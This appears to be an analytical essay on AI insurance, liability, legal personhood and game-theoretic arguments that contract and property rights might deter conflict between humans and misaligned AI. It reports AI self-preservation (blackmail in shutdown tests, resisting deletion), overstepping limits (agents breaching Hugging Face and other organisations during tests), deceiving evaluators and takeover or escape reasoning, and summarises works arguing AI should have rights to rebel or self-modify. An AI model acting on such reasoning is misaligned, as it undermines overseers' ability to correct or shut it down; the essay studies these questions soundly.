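Terrorism insurance is better evidence that insurance can spread losses than that it can prevent them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which Trout and colleagues say froze construction and grounded aircraft. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the government pays a large share of insurers' losses after a major attack, and total payouts cannot exceed $100 billion a year.

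The programme charges insurers nothing in advance, so it does little to reward precautions. That is tolerable for terrorism, because a landlord has limited control over whether someone bombs the building. AI developers have much more control over their models, so a free backstop would miss a good chance to reward careful developers.

Cyber insurance is probably the closest comparison, since it also covers software that changes faster than insurers can collect claims data, but its record is discouraging. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) finds that it has had little effect on security. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the market took about 20 years to mature and never built the checks it needed to control risk.

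Competition explains part of this. A cyber insurer that insists on an expensive inspection can lose the client to one that accepts a questionnaire. Trout acknowledges that critics have found insurers in various industries underpricing risks to gain customers and encouraging policyholders to tick boxes or hide information. A law that made AI insurance compulsory without requiring enough cover would probably encourage these practices, because many buyers would want only the cheapest certificate that allowed their agents to keep running.

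Insurers are most likely to make AI agents safer when they can check a precaution cheaply and would lose a lot of money if they misjudged it. A bookkeeping agent fits this fairly well, since the insurer can test it on thousands of old tax returns. It is much harder to test whether an advanced model would help someone build a weapon or would break out of its developer's control.

### Harms no insurer could pay for

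An insurer has the same problem with extreme losses as Shavell's man with $30,000. If an accident with probability *p* would do harm *h*, and the insurer can pay at most *L*, the part of the premium that covers the accident is about

*p* × min(*h*, *L*)

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If the developer's policy pays up to $10 billion, the premium for this risk is only about $10 million. A precaution that halved the chance of disaster would be worth $500 million a year to society but would cut the premium by about $5 million. Raising the limit to $1 trillion wouldn't help if the insurer had only $10 billion, since it would go bankrupt after paying that much.

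Weil accepts this and limits his mandate to harms that private capital can pay for. He also wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones. He argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as tighter containment of models during testing, also make catastrophes less likely, and cites the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as an example. This argument is reasonable for containment but less convincing for a model that behaves well when the stakes are low and fails only when they are very high.

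For these larger risks, Weil would let courts award punitive damages after a near miss. Suppose an escaped agent did $1 million of damage, and a court found that the same failure had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the $1 trillion disaster. The developer would owe $100 million in punitive damages on top of the $1 million. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* says part of such an award could go into an AI safety fund.

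*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, also by Weil, explains that American courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and that no precedent bases them on harm that never happened. Weil concedes that companies might learn to prevent near misses without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. He proposes basing the damages on how closely the two are linked, but a court would struggle to measure that link.

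Trout would prefer the government to insure these risks and charge developers for it. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), he argues that governments already act as implicit insurers of last resort, because companies expect to be rescued after a disaster. An explicit programme could charge riskier developers more, and he would spend the fees on research to reduce the risks. In the example above, a fair fee would be $1 billion a year, and taking the precaution would cut it by $500 million. He thinks such a programme would lead to less litigation than punitive damages and make it clearer to developers which risks to reduce.

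A backstop could also stop a disaster from spreading through the economy. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off a slowdown and insurers then suddenly withdrew cover. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered backstop and introduce it in stages. Investors could provide another layer by buying catastrophe bonds, which pay interest in normal years but lose money if a defined disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could make these bonds a condition of a developer's licence.

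The strongest objection to a state insurer is that somebody still has to estimate the 0.1%. If officials put the risk at 0.01% instead, the fee falls to $100 million and the state subsidises the danger, so developers would have a strong incentive to lobby for the lower figure. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* adds that people would argue over which events counted as AI incidents. The state's ability to pay is also limited. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, roughly three times annual federal revenue. Insurance could not compensate anyone for human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

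A backstop is still worth having for large but survivable losses, provided developers pay for it and keep a substantial share of the risk. A free backstop with a cap on liability would be the worst version, because it would protect developers most in the cases where they have the most harm to prevent.

### Could the AI system buy the policy?

*AI Legal Personhood* (Lopez, 2025) proposes a status called Digital Entity for qualifying AI systems. Each system with this status would be directly liable for its own choices, pay its own bills, and buy its own liability insurance.

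Insurance law generally requires an insurable interest, which means the policyholder must stand to lose something if the insured event happens. Britain's Parliament imposed this rule on life insurance in 1774 because people were using policies to bet on strangers' deaths. In liability insurance, the possible loss is the money a court might order the policyholder to pay. An AI system that nobody can sue has no such loss to insure. A legislature therefore couldn't wait for AI systems to get insurance before giving them any legal standing. It would have to make them liable before they got insurance, or at the same time.

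The system would also need its own money for the premium. An established AI bookkeeper with 300 clients and $720,000 in annual revenue could afford a $72,000 premium to cover everyday errors. A new one couldn't work without insurance, so it would have no income to pay its first premium. Someone would have to lend it the money, and that lender would probably want a say in how it ran the business.

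A $25,000 deductible, like a fine, would deter the AI bookkeeper only if losing the money interfered with its goals. Even then, it might be unable to make fewer errors, because their cause could lie in weights that only the developer can change.

The AI Rights Institute's *What We Believe and What We Don't Believe* argues that AI systems need computing power much as humans need food, and so would protect the reputation that lets them buy it. This assumes that they want to keep running. Refusing to insure them doesn't depend on that assumption, because if cloud providers turned away uninsured systems, an AI bookkeeper without insurance would stop working whether or not it wanted to continue.

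The most practical part of the institute's plan may be to hold companies liable if they supply computing power to malicious systems. However, this works because cloud providers have assets to lose, and has little to do with whether the AI system owns anything. The institute also warns that relying on the providers' liability alone would push rogue systems underground.

Insuring someone other than the AI system avoids most of these problems:

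| Policyholder | What it can do to reduce harm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system | Work more carefully, if it cares about losing money | Needs legal standing and its own assets |
| Its owner | Limit the agent's powers and check its work | Usually can't fix the model, and a self-owning AI has no owner |
| Its developer | Change the model | May face losses too large to insure |
| Its counterparties | Choose a safer agent | Strangers never chose to deal with the agent |

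For supervised agents and AI-managed companies, it is probably best to insure owners against everyday mistakes and developers against defects that many agents share. Owners and developers can both act on what an insurer tells them, and neither policy requires the AI system to own anything.

A self-owning AI might have no outside owner, and its developer might be impossible to trace. The bakery could then buy its own insurance against bookkeeping errors, perhaps at a discount if its AI bookkeeper had a good record. If the bookkeeper still got the tax rate wrong, the insurer would pay the bakery's $20,000 and could try to recover it from the AI system. But the insurer would collect nothing if the system had already spent its fees on computing power. A pedestrian hit by an ownerless delivery robot might have no insurance policy to claim on.

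## Would contract and property rights make advanced AI safer?

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that withholding private-law rights from AI systems makes violent conflict between them and humans more likely. Such a conflict would do far more harm than an ownerless robot hitting a pedestrian, though the pedestrian would have good reason to oppose self-owning AI. The argument concerns future systems that are roughly as capable as humans, can plan far ahead, and are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals people did not want them to have. It doesn't require the systems to be conscious or to hate anyone.

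### A game without rights

The law now treats an AI system as its owner's property. Suppose a company's goals overlap by 40% with those of its current system and by 80% with those of a possible replacement. The company will want to delete or retrain the current system, and the police and courts would help if the system resisted. A system that understood this would have a reason to act first, against both the company and the governments that would side with it.

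Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, humans and AIs, who can each attack or ignore the other. A human attack means shutting the AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. An AI attack is anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their own goals. In each cell, the AIs' payoff comes first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
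| AIs ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is therefore better for the AIs whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if they ignored each other.

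Only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers. It follows from assuming that war destroys resources and that attacking is better than being attacked. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit, such as one in which each side prefers peace as long as the other keeps it. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

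### A right not to be switched off

Humans could instead promise not to delete AI systems or change their goals without consent, while still making them work for human ends. In Salib and Goldstein's model, when humans mistreat AIs that don't fight back, this promise raises the AIs' payoff from zero to 1,500 and lowers the humans' payoff from 5,000 to 3,500.

With these numbers, the promise works, because the AIs do better by obeying (1,500) than by attacking (1,000), and humans do better by exploiting obedient AIs (3,500) than by leaving them alone (3,000). But humans would be safe only as long as they exploited the AIs. If they became kinder and stopped, the AIs could get 5,000 by attacking.

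The peace is also fragile. The AIs must get more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000, so they need more than 4,000 to share. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no division could satisfy both sides.

Even with favourable numbers, the AIs might not believe the promise. Treating them better costs humans money, so the AIs would expect humans to break the promise once keeping it became expensive, especially if humans feared that the AIs were growing stronger. That expectation alone would bring back the original game.

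### Many small trades

A right to make contracts is more credible because trade benefits both sides. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a buyer and a seller each get a payoff of 3 if they trade and 1 if they don't. Without courts, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5 and leaves the seller with nothing, so the seller never delivers. If a court makes the buyer pay damages, the payoff for cheating falls to 2, and both sides prefer an honest sale.

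Humans and AIs couldn't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But they could make ordinary bargains, such as an AI system designing a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use for its own goals.

Each side gains 3 from a trade, while a successful attack yields 5,000. But an attack ends the game, so the attacker gives up all later trades. After 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, more than it would have gained by attacking.

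Contracts would be worth little to an AI system without property rights, since its owner could take whatever it earned. The system would also need the right to sue anyone who damaged it, or people could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted a bad bargain. Salib and Goldstein compare the lack of these rights to conditions under the Portuguese Inquisition, which pursued wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and seized their assets. Foreigners could not collect debts from merchants it had imprisoned, so they became reluctant to trade with any Portuguese merchant.

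Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems every human right. They oppose rights to self-improvement, unsupervised copying and broad privacy, because AI systems could use these to gain power quickly or hide how much they have. They take no firm position on political rights.

### How much trust peace would need

The trading game has two stable outcomes, mutual trade and mutual attack, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. Salib and Goldstein therefore see law partly as a signal, because granting AI systems rights before they are dangerous would show that humans intend to trade.

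Their numbers imply how much trust this requires. Suppose one side thinks there is a probability *q* that the other won't attack, and expects trade to be worth *V* in total. Trading is then worth *qV*, while attacking is worth 5,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*). Trading is better only if

*q* > 1,000 / (*V* − 4,000)

| Number of trades expected | Total value of trade | Confidence needed that the other side won't attack |
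|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | About 4% |

The 1,667 trades are therefore enough only if each side is almost certain that it can trust the other. If trade will continue long into the future, each side needs much less trust.

Both sides also have to be patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and suggest in a footnote that including it would generally just require more trades. But if each trade is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/*d* in total. This exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06%, which is equivalent to a discount of about 20% a year with one trade a day, but less than 1% a year with one trade a month.

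The risk of replacement has the same effect as impatience. If each trade has a 0.1% chance of being the last, the expected total is only 3,000. An AI system that expected its developer to replace it soon might prefer to attack even if it had full contract rights.

The model also fixes an attacker's total at 5,000 no matter when it attacks, as if the attacker lost all its earnings from trade. A system that kept its savings could trade for years and then attack. Salib and Goldstein do assume that nobody knows which trade will be the last, since a player who knew would have no future trade to lose by attacking.

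### Would force pay better than trade?

Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI system strong enough to win a war might still prefer to settle, because war destroys resources and leaves less even for the winner. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a settlement that gave them 40% plus part of the 20% that war would have destroyed.

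The argument still works if the AI is stronger, but humans get a worse deal. If the AI had a 90% chance of winning, it could expect 72% of the total from war, so any settlement it accepted would leave humans with at most 28%. A right to sell vaccines would not by itself give the AI that much.

Salib and Goldstein concede that rights would not protect humans from a system that could defeat humanity very easily and needed nothing from it. In that case, they write, "we are dead either way". Rights would also do little for safety with systems so weak that humans can always control them. They propose rights for the wide range of systems between these extremes.

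For trade to continue, humans must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, which can make it worth hiring someone who is worse at the job than you are. In their example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her tax return in half an hour. An accountant would need a full hour and charge $300, but hiring the accountant still makes sense because the lawyer can bill $500 in the half hour she saves. Similarly, an AI system whose only goal was to find prime numbers might pay humans to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better itself.

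Whether these rights would make AI safer depends on which resource the AI is short of. If it is short of computing chips, it can save them by hiring humans, who don't need chips to stay alive. But humans do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

Suppose a technician's work is worth $50 a day to the AI, but the energy and land that support her are worth $80. The AI has a reason to hire her only as long as it can't take the energy and land. Similarly, farmers stopped feeding most of their horses after tractors arrived, even though the horses could still pull ploughs. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI might end the energy shortage by inventing fusion power. That is possible, but chips run on electricity, so an AI that wants more chips will usually want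 more energy.

Another objection is that a court cannot enforce a judgment against someone stronger than the state. Salib and Goldstein agree that law cannot produce peace if the underlying incentives favour war. In their model, though, courts only have to enforce small contracts, and the prospect of future trade prevents war. They would also deter war by keeping it harmful to AI systems, for example by preparing to cripple advanced chip production in an emergency. Losing that production would hurt AI systems far more than humans.

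A harder problem is that an AI could gain control without attacking anyone, by using its earnings to hire lobbyists, buy newspapers and fund election campaigns. The games don't include this option. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on buying weapons or political influence and a requirement to disclose how the system uses its computing power. Since a breach might do no immediate harm, they would base the penalty on how much the breach helped the system become ungovernable.

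These duties would help, but in the United States a ban on political spending might not survive a legal challenge like *Citizens United*, and AI systems with property could pay for one. Human shareholders or customers could also do the political spending for them.

### What an AI would do with its wages

Salib and Goldstein make a separate economic argument in Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a newsletter summary of a longer article. They compare company-owned AI systems to serfs and slaves, whose forced labour enriched their owners but made the rest of society poorer. They cite research finding that abolishing Russian serfdom raised industrial output by 39–86% and total output by nearly 18%.

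Suppose Dana's bookkeeping agent were a capable system with goals of its own, and it could keep 10% of its fees. Salib and Goldstein would expect it to work harder, because better work would earn it more to spend on those goals. It would have a reason to invent a faster way of checking accounts. It might switch from bookkeeping to auditing banks if that paid better, and higher pay would usually mean the work was more valuable. The bakery could also enforce its contracts against the agent directly, since the agent would have money to lose.

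The evidence about serfs applies less well to software, because a developer can train a model to work hard and then test whether it does. A landowner could not retrain a serf or compare a thousand copies of him. Salib and Goldstein reply that monitoring and punishment would be harder and more expensive with advanced AI than with humans. This may be true of a system clever enough to hide how well it could work, but much less so of Dana's present agent.

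Salib and Goldstein's point about choosing jobs is also only partly convincing. Developers already rent their models to almost anyone who pays, so the models often reach customers who value them highly. But developers have reasons to keep some of their models' work off the market. Salib and Goldstein ask, for example, whether OpenAI would let its best models do research for its rival Anthropic.

Humans would have to share the extra wealth with the AI systems. Salib and Goldstein point out that if the AIs consumed half of all resources, humans would be better off once the economy was more than twice as large as it would have been without AI rights. If rights raised growth from 3% to 5% a year, this would take about 36 years. If the AIs' share kept rising, it could take much longer or never happen. To address inequality, Salib and Goldstein propose taxing large fortunes, whether humans or AIs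 own them. Humans would need to keep enough political power to collect the tax.

Developers might also refuse to spend billions of dollars on a system that keeps its own wages. Salib and Goldstein suggest giving the developer a share of the earnings. But that would leave the AI system with less to gain from keeping the peace. If the developer took half of the system's gain from every trade, the system would need 3,334 trades instead of 1,667 before it gained more from trading than from attacking.

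### Rights for the AI's own sake

AI systems may also deserve rights whether or not those rights benefit humans. In *Humanlike*, Schwitzgebel (2026) defends rights for AI systems with humanlike moral standing. He argues that their designers should give them the capacity and the inclination to rebel if people mistreat them.

*Against Coercion* (2026) combines this kind of argument with one about safety. It argues that AI systems with no right to apply human values to themselves have reason to fake agreement with those values and plot a takeover. It proposes giving them the right to modify themselves and protecting them from any interference they have not agreed to. It also compares developers' claims to own AI systems with slaveholders' claims to own people.

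These rights conflict with the safety proposal. Salib and Goldstein would stop AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, while *Against Coercion* would let them rewrite their own weights. A developer who found a dangerous flaw in such a system would need the system's permission to fix it.

Salib and Goldstein think contract rights could still serve the moral purpose of protecting AI systems' interests. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could be conscious, and nobody knows what would be good for one if it were. A system that can make its own bargains doesn't have to wait for humans to settle these questions. This argument is reasonable for a capable system that understands its own interests. But contract rights wouldn't help a system that could suffer but had no skills to sell, and a model trained to please its customers might agree to bargains that were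 bad for it.

*Consider granting AIs freedom* predicts that AI systems might themselves ask for the right to own property, make contracts and bring legal claims so that they can pursue their goals more freely. People would probably take the request as a sign of misalignment and call for tighter safety measures.

### *The Rights Monster*

Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, also expects AI systems to join people and companies in campaigning for legal personhood, and he wants legislators to refuse it. He and Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, make the full case in *The Rights Monster*, a working paper from November 2026. They argue that personhood for the most advanced AI systems would be "both unjustified and disastrous".

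They consider both natural personhood, which humans have, and juristic personhood, which companies have. They think natural personhood requires consciousness, and that the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely. They also think that even a conscious AI system would not have the right kind of consciousness, partly because advanced systems increasingly resemble swarms.

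Salib and Goldstein's proposal does not depend on consciousness, so the more relevant part of Hoel and Aguirre's paper is the legal one, which covers loss of control, machine corporations and what they call the "grounding" paradox.

Loss of control is the most direct challenge. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in its AI system can now delete the system without asking anyone. If the system could sue, it might persuade a court to delay the deletion, and if it had money, it could rent servers elsewhere in the meantime. Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to have some such security, because a system that fears deletion has a reason to attack. But the same security would protect a system that is only pretending to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein expect humans to unite and withdraw the rights if an AI system attempted a takeover. That seems likely after a visible attack, but less likely if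 the system had gained its influence slowly and legally.

A machine corporation, such as Bayern's company without members, could give an AI system much the same powers without anyone declaring the system a person. Hoel and Aguirre recommend that natural persons stay in control, and call for registration and "readable decisions". *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) points out that governments could still dissolve the companies they create.

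The problem of grounding is what would justify a machine corporation's rights. If personhood rests on consciousness, an ordinary company's personhood is easy to justify because conscious humans own the company and benefit from its rights. A company owned and run only by unconscious AI systems would lack that justification. Salib and Goldstein could answer that its rights would benefit all the humans spared a war, but that answer holds only if the rights actually prevent one.

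### Models of conflict and evidence about AI

The games are models, not tests on AI systems. Salib and Goldstein chose the payoffs to illustrate an argument, so a game that ends in peace is not evidence that a real AI system would keep the peace.

The most important assumption is that conflict is practically certain without rights. In the model, rights can therefore delay a war but cannot make one more likely. Salib and Goldstein recognise that the delay could make the war worse if an AI used its earnings to become unbeatable. But if developers learn to build systems that reliably share human goals, or to contain those that don't, owned AI systems might never fight anyone, and rights would create a new danger. Research on AI control, which *Consider granting AIs freedom* associates with Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, aims at containment.

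The model also treats all humans as one player and all AIs as another. In practice, one developer decides whether to shut down a system, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. A developer that cheated its own AI could make other companies' systems less willing to trust humans. A contract with one AI system also would not bind a rival system with different goals.

Some experiments support the first half of the argument, that misaligned systems would resist their owners. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which models deceived people to achieve assigned goals or hid their real preferences during evaluation. These results are evidence of a motive for conflict, but they don't show that the same models would stop deceiving people if offered a fair deal. To test that, researchers would have to offer a model something it wanted in exchange for cooperation, then give it a chance to break the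 deal.

Meta's CICERO, an AI system that plays the board game Diplomacy, comes a little closer to such a test. It persuaded human players to form alliances with it and then broke them. The game's rules don't enforce alliances, so the betrayals fit Salib and Goldstein's view that promises need enforcement. But the game rewards conquest, and a system built to win it may not behave the way an AI would in a market.

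The evidence that trade promotes peace comes from humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A review of research on trade and war found that about twice as many studies linked trade to peace as found the opposite. There are exceptions, such as Britain and Germany, which traded heavily before going to war in 1914. In all these cases, the winners of a war would still have needed other people's labour, but an AI system that can copy itself may not.

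## Is the transition from supervised work to autonomy the most dangerous phase?

Even if trade could eventually keep the peace between humans and AI systems, the institutions it needs would take years to build, and AI agents are gaining autonomy in the meantime. This transition may therefore be the most dangerous phase. No known published work makes that claim in those words, but several come close.

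Lopez's *AI Legal Personhood* proposes temporary restrictions on newly independent AI systems, such as caps on transaction size and human oversight of critical decisions, to protect everyone "during the transition period". The AI Rights Institute argues that cooperation usually serves a self-interested system best, unless nobody has created a way to cooperate, "in which case the calculus inexorably tilts the other way". Salib and Goldstein expect that rules designed to hold humans accountable will fail once AI systems can operate without human oversight, and they want legislators to start work on new ones before then.

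All three papers say that the transition is dangerous, but none compares it with the years before or after. Four arguments could support the claim that it is the most dangerous phase. AI systems may do harm for which nobody is held responsible, they may have no lawful way to pursue their goals, they may gain influence that humans cannot take back, and a shift in power may tempt one side to strike first.

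### Harm that nobody answers for

Banteka (2021) argues in *Artificially Intelligent Persons* that AI systems operate at a growing distance from their developers and owners, which leaves gaps in accountability. That distance has grown since. Fortune (2024) reported that developers aimed to build "digital economic actors" that could trade shares and agree to contracts. It expected users who let agents search the internet to give them access to bank accounts next.

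Lopez imagines a large company whose AI system makes a strategic decision that loses $50 million. The board blames the chief executive, who blames the head of technology, who blames the AI team. Lopez calls this a "liability vacuum", but also says the company bears full liability under current law. The vacuum is inside the company, where no person made the decision, and an outsider with a claim would still know to sue the company.

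For supervised agents, the bigger change may be how long a mistake lasts. Suppose Dana checks a sample of her agent's tax returns every week, finds nothing wrong for a year and stops checking. If the agent then starts using a wrong tax rate, it could file 3,600 incorrect returns in a year, compared with about 70 if she had caught the error within a week. Dana is liable in both cases, but she can probably pay only for the smaller number of errors.

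So the accountability argument is strongest where the owner cannot pay or cannot be found. Both problems could outlast the transition. Marcus's 100 small companies, for example, are fully registered and legally responsible for their boilers, but they still leave most of the fire damage unpaid.

### The breaches of 2026

Two sets of incidents in 2026 show how accountability works when agents harm outsiders. On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that it had been attacked a few days earlier. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack during a test, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

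Hugging Face presumably paid for its own investigation and repairs at first, although it may have been able to claim on cyber insurance. It is not clear whether OpenAI compensated it. OpenAI lost time because it paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

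Officials at first responded mainly with investigations. Senator Josh Hawley opened one into OpenAI in September, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, but Axios reported that this inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. An investigation may lead to penalties or new rules, but it does not by itself compensate victims.

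In each case, a known developer with plenty of money was responsible for the agents. But the victims depended heavily on the developers to identify themselves. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days after Hugging Face made the attack public. A small firm running agents from an anonymous account might not have investigated, or might have kept quiet about what it found.

None of these incidents shows an AI system seeking economic independence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined it. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic's models were also taking tests. The incidents are good evidence that a developer can lose control of agents that have no legal rights, but they provide little evidence about agents trading in markets.

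### Goals with no lawful outlet

An AI system with its own goals has more reason to evade control if it has no legal way to pursue them. *Consider granting AIs freedom* predicts that the first such systems will be too weak to take over the world, so they would instead try to escape their developers or persuade people to free them. On this view, the danger arises because the systems can do more than the law allows.

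*Personhood for digital minds is good* names four things that determine whether an AI system takes part in society or turns against it: the value of taking part (*V*), the cost of defecting (*C*), the probability of success (*p*) and the value of a successful takeover (*T*). A simple way to combine them is to say that the system defects if

*pT* − *C* > *V*

Suppose an AI system values a successful takeover at 100 and loses 10 by attempting one, whether or not it succeeds. If the system has no rights, taking part in the economy is worth only 5 to it, so it attempts a takeover once its chance of success exceeds 15%. If it can earn money and spend it on its own goals, taking part might be worth 40, and it attempts a takeover only when its chance of success exceeds 50%.

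Rights therefore make a difference when defection has a 15% to 50% chance of success. The system cooperates even without rights below that range and defects even with them above it. The transition would be dangerous if AI systems became capable enough to reach this range before they had any rights. If the rights came first, the dangerous phase would start later.

But rights can also raise the chance that an attack succeeds, because a system with money can rent servers and hire people. Suppose that chance is 30% without rights and 55% with them, and that attacking is worth 20 without rights and 45 with them. Rights raise the value of taking part from 5 to 40, but attacking is still worth more, so the system attacks in both cases and is more likely to win if it has rights.

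An AI system can also want more than any reasonable law would allow. Rich people can own property and sue in court, yet some still evade tax. Defenders of AI rights can reply that most people obey most laws, whatever they want, because they rarely benefit from breaking them. That reply depends on good enforcement, which the transition period lacks.

The evidence that present systems have such goals is limited. Lopez cites tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of shutdown scenarios, and others in which models tried to disable oversight when shutdown conflicted with their assigned goal. He acknowledges that the technical abilities exist but "only the spontaneous motivation remains absent". This is a large concession. An agent that resists shutdown only when a tester gives it a reason to is not yet looking for a lawful way to survive, so the argument is mainly about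 future systems.

### Influence that is hard to take back

AI systems could also displace humans without breaking any law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that small improvements in AI could lead to an existential catastrophe by eroding human influence over the systems that run society. Existing trends and incentives could be enough to cause this, without hostile AI or any single breakthrough. Companies and governments could hand over one task after another because AI does each one better or more cheaply.

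Such influence might be hard to withdraw. Suppose AI agents keep the books of 5% of a state's small firms. If the state banned them after a scandal, human bookkeepers could take on the extra work. But suppose there is no ban, and ten years later the agents serve 90% of firms and most human bookkeepers have retired or changed jobs. A ban would then leave thousands of firms unable to file their taxes. Their owners would oppose it, as would the companies that rent computing power to the agents.

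If AI agents owned property, a legislature that later took it away might have to compensate them, because courts generally protect property that people acquired under an earlier law. A state that let AI systems own property as an experiment might therefore find it expensive to end the experiment, even if the original statute had an expiry date.

This is a good argument for making rules early, but it doesn't show that the transition is the most dangerous phase. Humans could lose influence just as easily to AI-managed companies whose shareholders are all human. The harm might also come long after the decisions that caused it. If legislators allow something irreversible in 2030 and humans lose control of their economy in 2060, which of those years was the dangerous one depends partly on how we define "dangerous".

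The forecast may be wrong because people could interrupt technical progress. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume progress continues uninterrupted while human power slowly declines. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work after the breaches of 2026, though the pauses were short and followed sudden incidents. A slow loss of influence might never produce an event alarming enough to make anyone stop.

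*Gradual Disempowerment* recommends limiting the growth of AI's influence and finding ways to strengthen human influence. According to the paper, this will probably take a great deal of research, regulation and international coordination. An insurance requirement or a register of agents would be only a small part of that work, since both are designed for agents that cause identifiable harm.

### Why the declining side might strike first

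*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why two rational sides might fight even though war destroys things they could have divided. They may have private information about their own strength and a reason to misrepresent it. They may also face a commitment problem, in which both prefer some bargain to war but at least one side cannot credibly promise to keep it.

Suppose two sides are dividing something worth 100, and the winner of a war would take all of it. Fighting costs each side 10. The stronger side would win with probability 0.7 now but only 0.4 later, because its rival is growing. Its choice depends on three sums:

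- By fighting now, the declining side can expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60.
- By fighting later, the rising side could expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50, so it will accept no less than 50 in a later settlement.
- That leaves the declining side with at most 100 − 50 = 50 if it waits.

The declining side therefore attacks now, even though a deal could leave both sides better off. The rising side can expect only 20 from a war today (0.3 × 100 − 10), so it would promise to leave its rival 65 and keep 35. But once the balance had shifted, it could get 50 by fighting, so its rival can't rely on the promise.

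More generally, if the declining side's chance of winning falls from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the stake is *S* and fighting costs each side *c*, it prefers to attack now when

(*p*₁ − *p*₂)*S* > 2*c*

In the example, the fall in the declining side's chance of winning is worth 30, and the two sides' combined costs of war are 20. If the chance fell only to 0.55, the declining side could keep up to 65 by waiting. War would also be less attractive if it cost each side 20, because fighting now would be worth 50 to the declining side, while waiting could be worth up to 60.

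An early transfer can also prevent the war, because the declining side then relies less on a promise. Suppose the rising side lets the declining side take 20 of the 100 immediately and use it up, so that nobody can take it back. After the shift, the rising side could expect 38 from fighting over the remaining 80, so it would accept a split that leaves the declining side up to 42. That brings the declining side's total to as much as 62, slightly more than it would get from war. The rising side gets 38, much more than the 20 it would get from war.

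Powell (2006) shows that this kind of preventive war is closely related to two other commitment problems that Fearon describes. One arises when attacking first gives an advantage, and the other when the two sides are bargaining over something that will affect their future strength, as with Czechoslovakia in the Munich Crisis of 1938. A dispute over whether AI systems may own data centres would be an example of the second problem, because owning them would make the AI systems stronger in every later dispute.

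### Which side is declining?

According to *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018), the standard models of Fearon and Powell imply that a rising state will not go to war, because it gains by keeping the peace while it grows. The paper also notes exceptions, including Germany and Japan in the Second World War. If AI systems are becoming more powerful, humans are the declining side, so the standard models predict that humans would attack first.

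This makes good behaviour during the transition hard to interpret. Lopez would observe each AI system for months before giving it legal status, and test whether it honoured contracts when enforcement seemed unlikely. A system that intended to cooperate forever would pass, but a system that was waiting until it could win might also pass if it recognised the test. If both passed, Lopez would relax the restrictions on both.

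Unlike AI systems as a group, an individual system that its developer is about to replace has little to gain by waiting, because it will soon lose all its power.

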